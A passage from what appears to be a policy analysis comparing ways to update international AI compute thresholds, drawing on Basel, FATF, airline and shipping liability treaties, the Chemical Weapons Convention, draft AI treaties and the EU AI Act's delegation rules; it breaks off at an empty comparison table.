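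Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank supervisor, expects a final vote on the rules this month. They would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026). Even on that schedule, a package agreed in December 2017 would reach American banks around the middle of 2027, nine and a half years later, whereas Montreal Protocol adjustments took seven to ten months.

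British regulators also delayed their start date by a year to see what the United States would do, and the European Commission postponed the trading rules so that European banks would not be at a disadvantage. Non-binding standards thus give states the same reason to wait as ordinary treaty amendments do, because a country that enacts first bears the cost while its competitors decide.

### FATF's ceilings

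FATF's standards set monetary thresholds that trigger duties, much as a compute threshold does. Banks must check the identity of a one-off customer whose transaction exceeds 15,000 dollars or euros, and they must send identifying details with cross-border transfers above 1,000 dollars or euros.

These numbers are ceilings, so a country can set its own threshold lower but not higher. The EU, for example, is cutting its figure for one-off transactions to €10,000 from July 2027. A cautious government can therefore act without waiting for the others.

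This arrangement would suit compute thresholds well. If experts agreed on a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, no government with a legal compute threshold would have to change its number, because the EU's is already lower and the others match it. A country without such a law could copy the figure. Any disagreement would be about the counting rules and extra tests, such as the revenue test in the three American states. The ceiling would start to matter only when experts proposed to lower it.

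In June 2025, FATF revised Recommendation 16, which covers payments, after two public consultations that drew more than 300 responses (FATF, 2025). The new version clarifies which company in a payment chain must supply the required information. It keeps the 1,000 threshold for personal cross-border transfers and standardises what must accompany those above it: the sender's name, address and date of birth. Banks will also have to use tools against fraud and error, such as checking the recipient's bank details.

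The changes come into force by the end of 2030, five and a half years after the decision. The delay gives banks time to rebuild their payment systems. A similar delay would leave a revised compute threshold out of date before it took effect. If algorithmic efficiency kept doubling every nine months, developers would by then need less than a hundredth of the compute for the same performance.

FATF's main tool for getting countries to comply is the mutual evaluation. A team of experts from other countries and international bodies reviews a country's laws, visits it, and rates both the rules and how well they work in practice. FATF publishes the ratings. A country with poor results has to report back on its progress, and FATF can put it on a public list of countries with serious weaknesses. Foreign banks then tend to treat customers from that country as riskier, which puts pressure on its government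 even though FATF cannot fine anyone. In October 2025 FATF published the method its evaluators will use for the new Recommendation 16, so governments know years before the deadline how FATF will judge them.

The pressure is weaker on powerful countries. Foreign banks can avoid a small country on a FATF list, but few could manage without access to American banks. The American threshold for sending information with a transfer is $3,000, three times FATF's ceiling, and dates from 1995. In 2020 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, proposed lowering it to $250 for cross-border transfers. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that FinCEN and the Federal Reserve received nearly 3,000 comments and dropped the plan in November 2026. Some commenters warned that the lower threshold would burden small institutions and make it harder to send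 money to family abroad. Others argued that inflation justified a higher threshold.

### What happens to a number that nobody indexes

FATF has used the 15,000 figure since 2003. American prices have risen by roughly 80% since then, so the threshold is now worth about $8,300 in 2003 dollars. Inflation extends the rule to smaller transactions in real terms each year, although nobody decided to make it stricter.

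An older example is the US currency transaction report, which banks must file when a customer deals in more than $10,000 of cash in a day. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that the Treasury set this threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880. Banks' filings have grown by about 62% since 2002, and law enforcement used only a small share of those the GAO examined. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%.

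The Treasury set the number in a regulation, so it could have updated it at any time without a treaty, a foreign government's agreement or a new law. The number still stayed the same for more than fifty years. A shared compute threshold could therefore go out of date even under a procedure that makes changes easy, unless someone has to review it on a schedule.

One reason to leave such a threshold unchanged is that some investigators find the extra reports useful. The IRS (2026) says that its criminal investigators searched cash reports about a million times in fiscal year 2025. But among cases that began with a financial filing, only about 9% started from a cash report, against 89% from a suspicious activity report, which banks file when a transaction looks wrong. Investigators, who know the reports best, have little reason to ask for fewer because they benefit from a low threshold while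 banks pay for most of the paperwork.

A House bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and require an update every five years. A committee sent it to the full House on 19 March 2026, but The Lobby's page tracking the bill still lists a House vote as pending.

Senators introduced their own version, the *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), in October 2025. It too would raise the cash threshold to $30,000, and according to the Senate Banking Committee (2025) it would raise the thresholds for suspicious activity reports from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000. The $30,000 threshold is about two-fifths of the 1972 figure adjusted for inflation.

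The Treasury may act first. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is considering higher thresholds and might also take account of how long a bank has known a customer. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve is considering adjusting its own fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, which would be a simple case of indexing by formula.

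A compute threshold would drift much faster than these. Inflation took 51 years to erode the cash threshold by a factor of about seven. With algorithmic efficiency doubling every nine months, a compute threshold would drift that far in a little over two years.

Neglecting a compute threshold would also do more harm than neglecting a monetary one. Inflation pushes more harmless transactions over a monetary threshold, which creates unnecessary paperwork but rarely lets a criminal escape notice. An agency that neglects its compute threshold could miss the models it most needs to see.

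### Certifying countries instead of companies

The fullest attempt to apply this approach to AI came from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries for how well they regulate AI. They took parts of the design from FATF and from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. It would work like this:

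1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI, meaning all AI except what governments build for military, intelligence or similar purposes.
2. Each country's own regulator applies the standards to the developers there.
3. The organization checks whether the country's rules and regulator meet the standards, and certifies the country if they do.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones. They can also restrict exports to those countries of the specialised chips that AI developers need.

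Aviation already works much like this. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's safety oversight falls short of international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China and the EU have similar policies. A country whose airlines want to fly to large markets therefore has a strong reason to keep its rules up to date, even though no foreign inspector can change them.

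Trager and colleagues add that the organization could refuse to certify a country unless its laws included the import ban. Every member's law would then already require the punishment for breaking the rules, so states would have to act together to stop the punishment rather than to impose it. This would avoid the usual problem, in which each state hopes the others will punish the violator.

The same condition could apply to a compute threshold. If experts lowered the threshold, each country would have to enact the new one by a deadline or lose its certificate. Basel has no such penalty, and a deadline backed by one might have shortened the nine-year wait in the United States. The proposal doesn't specify how the standards themselves would change, but it calls for states to negotiate that process, along with the rest of the structure, within six months of a global summit.

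Leaving the inspections to national regulators could also reassure countries with leading developers, which worry that foreign inspectors could steal or leak their technology. Under this plan, local officials would deal with the companies. The organization could offer monitoring as a service to countries without enough experts.

The plan is weakest against the United States, where it would matter most. By the proposal's figures, private AI investment in 2022 was about $47 billion in the United States, $13 billion in China and $4 billion in the United Kingdom. If the United States failed to enact a new threshold, other countries would have to ban goods made with American AI, which would do great damage to their own businesses, so they would probably find a reason to certify the United States anyway. The threat of a ban would work better on a small country that hoped to attract developers with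 loose rules, and that may be enough to justify having it.

Import bans also require officials to know which AI went into a product. The proposal describes a certification scheme for timber in which auditors trace the wood from forest to shop. Software is harder to trace, because a customs officer cannot tell which model helped write the code in a car. A ban on access to the models would be easier to enforce.

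### An impact study for compute

Regulators could copy Basel's practice by measuring the likely effects of a new compute threshold before adopting it. They would ask each large developer to report the compute for its recent and planned training runs under each proposed counting rule. They could then count the models above 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, and compare the lists with safety test results to see which worrying models a higher threshold would miss.

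Regulators would first have to choose a target. Basel had a simple one, keeping total capital about the same. For compute, regulators could keep the number of covered models manageable by raising the threshold over time, or keep models of a given ability covered by lowering it. An impact study can show governments the consequences of each choice, but experts cannot make that choice for them by collecting more data.

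Confidentiality would be harder to protect for AI developers than it was for banks. The Basel Committee protected individual banks by combining results from hundreds of them across countries. Only a handful of developers train models above 10^26 FLOP, so even an average could reveal a company's plans to its rivals. Regulators would probably have to publish ranges, or only the number of models above each threshold.

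They would also have to work quickly. The Committee issued instructions for its fifth study in September 2005 and made its decision eight months later. That was fast for banking, but at its recent pace algorithmic efficiency would nearly double in that time. Compute regulators could save most of those months by collecting the figures continuously, since developers know how much compute they plan to use before a run begins.

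## Letting a formula move the number

States can also include a formula for updating a number when they first write a treaty. An official applies the formula on a set date, and the new figure takes effect unless enough governments object. Limits on airlines' liability have risen this way three times since 2009 without a diplomatic conference. A compute threshold could be updated similarly, but the airline formula relies on official price statistics, and governments have no equivalent statistics for algorithmic efficiency.

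### Agreeing once

Under the Montreal Protocol and the Basel standards, somebody has to propose a change and others have to agree. Otherwise the old number stays, as it has for American cash reports since 1972. With a formula, the number changes even if nobody acts, and a government that prefers the old figure has to organise opposition. This default suits a compute threshold, which goes out of date quickly.

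A formula may also be easier to negotiate than a number. Governments know which of their companies next year's threshold would cover, but they mostly don't know which ones a formula would cover over the next twenty years, so they have less reason to fight over the formula. Developers also benefit, because they can estimate the future threshold before they plan a training run.

A formula also makes frequent changes practical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, warns that compute thresholds may need very frequent updates. A treaty conference could hardly meet every three months, but an official could repeat a calculation that often.

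The drawback of a formula is that states have to choose the right one at the start. If they choose badly, scheduled updates will move the threshold to the wrong level.

### How airline liability limits rise

The 1999 Montreal Convention, which is unrelated to the ozone treaty, covers claims against airlines on international flights. It replaced a 1929 treaty that states had amended by separate protocols in 1955, 1971 and 1975. Those protocols split the treaty's members much as the ozone amendments did.

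The Convention sets its limits in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) defines as a mix of major currencies. One SDR was worth about $1.33 in October 2024. The original figure for a passenger's death or injury was 100,000 SDRs. An airline cannot escape liability up to that amount, but it can avoid paying more by proving that it was not at fault. Lower limits apply to delays, baggage and cargo.

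Article 24, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air* (2004), sets out how the limits change:

1. Every five years, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that keeps the treaty's records, calculates inflation since the last revision. It uses a weighted average of consumer prices in the countries whose currencies make up the SDR.
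2. If inflation has not exceeded 10%, the limits stay the same.
3. If it has, ICAO notifies every party of the new limits.
4. The parties have three months to object. If a majority do, the change fails and ICAO refers the matter to a meeting.
5. Otherwise, the new limits apply to all parties six months after the notice.

If inflation passes 30%, one-third of the parties can ask for a revision without waiting for the five-year review.

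| Review | Inflation since last revision | Passenger limit (SDRs) | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13.1% | 113,100 | 30 December 2009 |
| 2014 | Not above 10% | 113,100 | No change |
| 2019 | 13.9% | 128,821 | 28 December 2019 |
| 2024 | 17.9% | 151,880 | 28 December 2024 |

Each new limit is the old one multiplied by the inflation factor, so the latest is 128,821 × 1.179, or about 151,880. ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) confirms this figure, which was worth about $202,500 when ICAO announced it. *Up, up and away* (2024), a note by the law firm HFW, confirms that the 2014 review changed nothing. The inflation of those years still raised passengers' limits later, because the treaty measures inflation from the previous revision, not the previous review.

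Anyone can check the calculation, because it uses figures from a public IMF database. IATA's *Montreal Convention* (2024), a memo from the airlines' trade association, reproduces the letter that ICAO sent to governments on 28 June 2024. The letter gives a price index of 117.9 for 2023, with 2018 as 100. In 2022, for example, prices rose 8.0% in the United States, 8.4% in the euro area and 2.0% in China. The weighted average, which also includes smaller shares for Britain and Japan, was about 7%.

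With 140 parties, around 70 would have had to object to stop the change. According to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)403* (2024), the European Commission saw no reason to object to a technical review that followed a calculation method clearly defined in the treaty, and it proposed that member states not object either. Governments only had to decide whether ICAO had applied the method correctly, not how much an injured passenger should receive, which they might have argued about for months.

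The formula has also adapted to a change in the world economy without an amendment to the Convention. When the IMF added the Chinese yuan to the SDR in 2016, Chinese prices became part of the calculation, because the states had in effect accepted in advance whatever currencies the IMF would choose.

National law can still lag behind. HFW warned in October 2024 that India, Singapore and the UK might not update their rules by the December deadline, but it had not seen any defendant use a government's inaction to keep the old limits.

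### A cap on increases for shipping

States can also use a formula to restrict changes without using it to determine them. The 1996 Protocol to the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC) limits a shipowner's total liability for an accident based on the size of the ship. Article 8 in the Norwegian government's *Protocol of 1996 to amend the convention on limitation of liability* allows states to raise these limits through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

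At least half the parties must ask for a change, and the IMO's Legal Committee must then approve it by a two-thirds majority of the parties voting. The parties tacitly accept the new limits unless a quarter of them reject the change within 18 months. If accepted, the limits take effect 18 months later for every party that has not left the Protocol.

The new limits cannot exceed the 1996 figures plus 6% a year, compounded, and can never be more than three times the 1996 figures. The treaties on oil pollution from tankers use the same two caps, according to the body that pays compensation under them (IOPC Funds, 2018). A state that joins can therefore work out the highest limits it could have to accept without a new treaty.

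The parties have had one well-documented argument over how much of the allowance to use, recorded in IMO's *Report of the Legal Committee on the Work of Its Ninety-Ninth Session* (2012). Twenty of them had proposed an increase after fuel spills such as the one from the *Pacific Adventurer* off Queensland in 2009. Australia wanted the maximum increase, which had reached 147% by then. Japan proposed no more than 45%, its estimate of inflation up to 2010. Supporters of the maximum pointed to two Norwegian spills whose costs had exceeded the limits by $23 million and $36 million. Their opponents replied that fuel spill claims had exceeded the limits in only ten reported incidents since 2000, under 2% of all reported claims.

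Delegates also disagreed about how to measure inflation. The Protocol tells the committee to consider changes in monetary values but names no price index. Australia brought a study by the accounting firm KPMG estimating average inflation at 3.1% a year in the member states and 4.1% worldwide, along with a separate analysis of commodity prices. The committee took Japan's method, extended it to 2012 and adopted an increase of 51%, or about 2.6% a year, well under the 6% cap.

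The new limits entered into force on 8 June 2015, according to IMO's *Amendments to 1996 Protocol to Convention on Limitation of Liability* (2015), four and a half years after the IMO circulated the proposal. For deaths and injuries on small ships, the limit rose from 2 million to 3.02 million SDRs. The new limits did not take effect in the UK until 30 November 2016 because the government first had to pass secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under an existing law), according to *Increasing limits under the amended 1996 protocol of the LLMC*, a notice from the ship insurer The Shipowners' Club.

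EU shipping law avoided this delay in one respect. A directive already required shipowners to carry insurance in line with the Protocol, so the higher limits had direct effect in the EU, as the European Commission's *LLMC 1996 amendments entry into force (8/06/2015)* (2016) reports. Countries could do the same for compute by writing "the threshold currently in force under the treaty" into their laws instead of a specific number.

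A compute treaty could borrow the caps as well. States might agree that the threshold can never fall by more than half in a year, or below 10^24 FLOP, without a full amendment. Cautious governments would then know how far the formula could lower it. But if the cap were too tight, the threshold would fall too slowly to keep up with gains in efficiency. If efficiency doubled every nine months, developers would need a sixteenth as much compute after three years, while the threshold could have fallen only to an eighth of its original level.

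### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

A relative threshold is also a formula. Heim and Koessler contrast a fixed value that regulators have to update with one that moves by rule, such as the compute of the largest model so far or a tenth of it. Epoch AI already uses a rule like this for research. In its public database, *Data on AI Models*, it counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

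Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe how a regulator could apply such a rule. Every three months, it would identify the largest existing model. For the next three months, the regulator's requirements would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The threshold would stay fixed within each period, so a developer starting a run would know whether the model would reach it.

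To compare this with fixed thresholds, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models developers would release up to 2028. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, with 30–40% of it used to train models for release. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table shows the median forecast, with the 90% range in brackets.

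| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The totals for the fixed thresholds include models from earlier years, while the last column counts only new ones. Counting only new models and going by the medians, about 22 would cross 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the relative threshold would catch about 15 a year throughout. An office with enough staff to review 15 models a year could therefore keep up under the relative threshold.

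Epoch AI projects around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, which is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24. Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. The true counts are probably higher because the database includes only notable models.

The steady count also comes partly from the assumptions. How many models fall within a factor of ten of the largest depends mainly on how concentrated training is. Few runs can come close to one that takes half of all training compute, but many can if it takes only a twentieth. Kumar and Manning drew the largest run's share from the same range for every year from 2025 to 2028, so the count was unlikely to change much. The historical count rose from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021, then fell to 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, so it varied but didn't show the rapid growth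 that fixed thresholds produce.

A relative threshold also lets one company move the threshold for everyone. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, and that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a rival completes a run ten times larger, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26. A new model trained with 10^26 FLOP is then no longer covered, although it is as capable as it would have been the day before. In a treaty between China and the United States, the country with the largest run would in effect set the threshold for the other.

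The regulator also has to know the size of the largest training run, and many developers do not publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI estimated from test scores that Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but marked the estimate as low-precision. Treaty members would therefore have to require confidential reports, and a secret run by a company or an army would leave the threshold too low. Officials would also have to round the published threshold, since anyone could multiply an exact one by ten to get the size of the largest run.

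### Two formulas for a shared threshold

A treaty on compute could use either of two simple formulas:

- **The efficiency formula** divides the original threshold by the improvement in algorithmic efficiency since the treaty began. If developers need half as much compute for the same performance, the threshold halves. It is meant to keep models of a given ability covered.
- **The frontier formula** sets the threshold at a fixed fraction, such as a tenth, of the largest training run at the last review. It is meant to keep the number of covered models manageable.

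Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and the largest run uses 10^27. Suppose also that efficiency doubles every nine months and the largest run grows fourfold a year, the low end of the four- to fivefold trend that Kumar and Manning cite.

| Time since the treaty began | Efficiency formula | Frontier formula |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 years | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
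| 3 years | 6 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After three years, the results differ by a factor of about 1,000. States never faced a choice like this with inflation indexing, because they all accepted that the limits should keep their original value. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports at least the idea behind the frontier formula, since it treats 10^26 as a threshold that should rise so that it affects only a few systems.

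The frontier formula would be easier to run than the efficiency formula, because each large developer would report only one number. The efficiency formula needs an official index of algorithmic efficiency, which does not exist. The drafters of the Montreal Convention could refer to the consumer price indices that governments publish, but for algorithmic efficiency there are only research estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. After one year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^25 with the lowest estimate and to 1.7 × 10^24 with the highest.

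The estimates differ partly because researchers have to choose a level of performance to measure at. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that, for programs that label images, the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. At 88%, close to the best result at the time, it halved in less than a month. Negotiators who knew this could each pick the level that gave the threshold they wanted.

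Researchers are trying to build a better measure of AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts different tests on a common scale of ability, then looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute. Its data were insufficient to show whether efficiency improves at the same rate for small and very large training runs, which matters for a treaty aimed at the largest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that the group moved its Capabilities Index, which combines test results into one score, to a new statistical method in November 2026. Statistical offices also revise their methods, but governments have agreed to rely on them and have no such agreement with a private research group.

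An official index would probably have to come from a body named in the treaty, much as Article 24 relies on the IMF's currency weights. That body would need confidential compute figures from developers, who would have an interest in the result. A developer that kept an efficient training method secret would slow the measured gain and keep the threshold high, whereas an airline can do little to change the consumer price index.

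Until an index exists, states could guess a rate. Dividing the threshold by ten every 30 months would match efficiency doubling every nine months and need no data. But the shipping cap shows how wrong a guess can be. At 6% a year, it allowed limits to rise 147% by 2012, when inflation calculated by Japan's method was 51%. The error did no harm because 6% was only a ceiling. If the limits had risen automatically at that rate, shipowners would have faced liability more than 60% higher than inflation justified. The uncertainty about efficiency is far larger, so a guessed rate for compute would need frequent checks.

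The timetable would also have to be much shorter than the airline one. With a nine-month doubling time, efficiency gains pass 10% in under six weeks, so a trigger at that level would go off at almost every review. A trigger set at a doubling of efficiency would make more sense. Efficiency would rise by nearly 60% during a six-month notice period, but the formula could allow for this by calculating the threshold for the day it takes effect.

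Even if a formula moved the threshold, somebody would need the power to overrule the result. Heim and Koessler want regulators to be able to adjust a threshold that moves by rule, because regulators may learn more about which models are risky. A majority of the airline treaty's parties can stop an increase, but they cannot substitute another figure without a meeting. If a compute threshold moved every few months, the formula could change it again before the parties met.

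## Letting a standing body set the number: draft AI agreements and the EU Commission

A formula handles only the changes that its drafters foresaw. States could instead let a permanent organisation set the compute threshold, with its staff changing the number between meetings of governments. Two draft AI treaties published in 2025 would do this, and the European Commission already has such a power over the EU's threshold. This is in principle the fastest of the four approaches, but the Commission has not changed the EU's figure since the AI Act came into force in August 2024, although France, Germany and a number of experts have asked for a change.

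### The case for delegation

If a developer found a training method that cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability by 90%, a lower threshold would take at least 14 months to apply under the Montreal Protocol's timetable. An efficiency formula would lower the threshold only after somebody measured the gain, and the developer might keep the method secret. A permanent body could act the same week it found out. It might also find out sooner, because its staff would already be reading developers' reports, and companies would probably rather give confidential figures to a few officials than to a conference of governments.

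According to a review by Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler think regulators should revise thresholds as often as "every couple of months". An office can do this, but no treaty conference meets often enough.

A permanent body can also act on weaker evidence, because it can correct the threshold the next month and a mistake would affect developers for only a few weeks. Governments that need a year to change the threshold have good reason to wait for strong evidence.

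The EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order and California's vetoed SB 1047 all followed this reasoning and left threshold revisions to officials. Those officials answer to one political system, but an international body would answer to governments that compete with each other. Treaty drafters therefore have to decide how much the body may do before a single government can stop it.

### A thirty-day emergency power

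The most detailed answer comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. Four of its staff, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It has three compute thresholds:

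- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it beforehand and show officials the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limits low to leave room for better algorithms, and call them best guesses that need further study.

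A Director-General would run the coalition's technical body and could change the thresholds as follows:

1. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General changes a threshold immediately.
2. The new threshold applies for thirty days.
3. After that, it survives only if the Executive Council approves. The United States and China are the council's only initial members, and each has a veto.

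Suppose a Chinese company is halfway through an approved run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP when the Director-General lowers the ban threshold from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23. The company presumably has to stop. If China then refuses to approve the change, the threshold returns to 10^24 after thirty days and the run can resume. The delay is annoying but probably bearable for the company, and it gives the two governments time to look at the evidence.

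The Director-General would have some independence. The council appoints this official for four years and can recall them, but it acts only by consensus, so neither government could appoint or remove the official alone. However, each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The draft leaves unclear whether either government could use that veto to end an emergency change before the thirty days are up.

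The same power covers the limit on how many chips a company may run together without monitoring, which the draft sets at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the Director-General lowered the ban to 10^23, the same chips could reach it in 73 days, and the limit on chips would have to fall too.

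The emergency power doesn't cover the rule for counting operations. The draft counts either the operations a developer performs or their equivalent in 16-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI training, whichever is higher. The Director-General can propose changes to technical definitions like this one, but cannot impose temporary thirty-day changes. A developer who found a way around the counting rule would therefore have more time before the rules changed than one who found a more efficient training method.

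When the two governments disagree, the old threshold comes back. That default favors whichever government wants looser rules, because a fixed threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues try to slow this drift in their draft by restricting research into better AI algorithms and limiting runs above 10^22 FLOP to an approved list of techniques. If this worked, the threshold would drift slowly and the emergency power would rarely matter. But research is harder to police than compute, because inspectors can count chips, while a new training method can start as an idea on a whiteboard. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find such methods.

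### A secretariat with a majority behind it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the same institute, also published a draft treaty online to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same three thresholds but gives no single country a veto over them. Its Article IV lets the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff of a new international agency, modify the thresholds, and Article XIV requires a majority vote of the agency's Executive Council for each change.

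Oddly, changing the threshold for everyone would be easier than making an exception to it. The agency needs two-thirds of the council to exempt particular activities, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but only a bare majority to change the threshold. A bare majority that failed to get an exemption for a medical model could therefore raise the threshold for all models instead. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and a real treaty would need at least the same majority for both.

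The two drafts also treat delay by the agency differently. In the book's version, a planned run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP goes ahead if the agency hasn't replied within 30 days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the run cannot start without written approval, so a slow reply holds it up.

Article XIII of the book's draft provides a regular source of evidence for revising the thresholds, because it lets the agency test models that developers have trained within the limits. If a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP turned out to be good at designing viruses, the secretariat could take that to the council as a reason to lower the threshold for the ban.

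Changes to the treaty's purposes or voting procedures need a full amendment, which a third of the parties must support considering and all of them must accept. A change can also pass more quickly if the council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days. The parties would hold a review conference every three years. That is far too infrequent for a compute threshold, so the secretariat would do nearly all the work of keeping it current.

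### What happened when states used the 90-day rule

The amendment rules closely match those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons. There, too, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment and a single negative vote defeats it. Article XV of the Convention adds a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, including the lists of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection:

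1. A state proposes a change, and the Director-General of the treaty's organisation has up to 60 days to assess its consequences.
2. The Executive Council, made up of 41 states, has up to 90 days to recommend for or against it.
3. If the council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved.
4. If a party does object, the full conference of the parties decides at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
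5. The change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties, unless they choose another period.

If every step takes the time allowed and nobody objects, a change needs about 14 months, the same as the Montreal Protocol's minimum.

The best-known use of the procedure followed the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers poisoned him with a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which was not on the lists. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents, and the council recommended the proposal in January 2019. An objection then sent it to the full conference. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, had put forward its own list. In November 2019 the conference adopted the three countries' proposal and a revised version of Russia's, both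 by consensus, and the changes took effect in June 2020.

The 90-day rule therefore did not settle the matter, and the whole process took about 20 months. Treating silence as consent works well for changes that nobody minds, but for a compute threshold, the country whose developers stand to lose most would be the most likely to object. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, two-thirds of the conference can outvote an objector. The book's draft has no such fallback, so one rejection leaves only an amendment that every party must accept. That is tolerable for changes to the treaty's purposes, but it would be a poor way to change a threshold if the secretariat ever had trouble using its own power to do so.

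The delay did little legal harm in the Novichok case, because the Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. An AI treaty could include a similar provision. The first article of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement forbids developing superintelligence by any means, as well as activities that materially advance towards it, so a dangerous training run just below the threshold might still break the treaty. That violation would be much harder to prove than a chemical attack, which leaves victims and residues.

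### A network of national institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would divide the work among several bodies instead of creating one agency. Above a compute threshold, developers would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of government institutes like Britain's AI Security Institute would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The structure is meant to adapt as research progresses.

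The network would be the natural body to update the threshold, since its members would see the audit results. The exact number would matter less than under a ban because the network would have the power to pause, but auditors would see nothing below the threshold, so the threshold would still have to fall over time. The institutes would also need a way to settle disagreements, such as a chair or a voting rule. An American institute and a Chinese one would each report to its own government, so without such a rule the network could decide only what both governments accepted.

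Finland and Norway are leading an initiative for a new international body with a more modest job, monitoring AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed it and the EU backs it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The United States opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Without American support, a monitoring body could still gather evidence about when a threshold had become outdated, but it could hardly require American developers to follow a new one.

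### How the Commission can change the EU's threshold

The EU is the best real-world test of delegation because the Commission can already change a compute threshold for 27 countries at once. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when this is necessary for it to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware.

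The wording creates a duty but sets no deadline, and it doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that an update would make sure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". On that reading, the threshold should probably rise as the largest training runs grow.

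The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the AI Act this July, contains the current rules for delegated acts. After adopting an act, the Commission notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. Either can object within three months or extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission early that they won't object, so a change that everyone wanted could in principle take only weeks.

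Blocking a delegated act is hard because, under the EU's treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, which means more than half of the governments. France and Germany could not block a change on their own. They could not force one either, because only the Commission can propose a delegated act.

Either the Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, although acts already in force remain valid. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless one of them opposes this. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, or by about the end of October 2028.

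| Arrangement | Who can change the number | Who can stop the change | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
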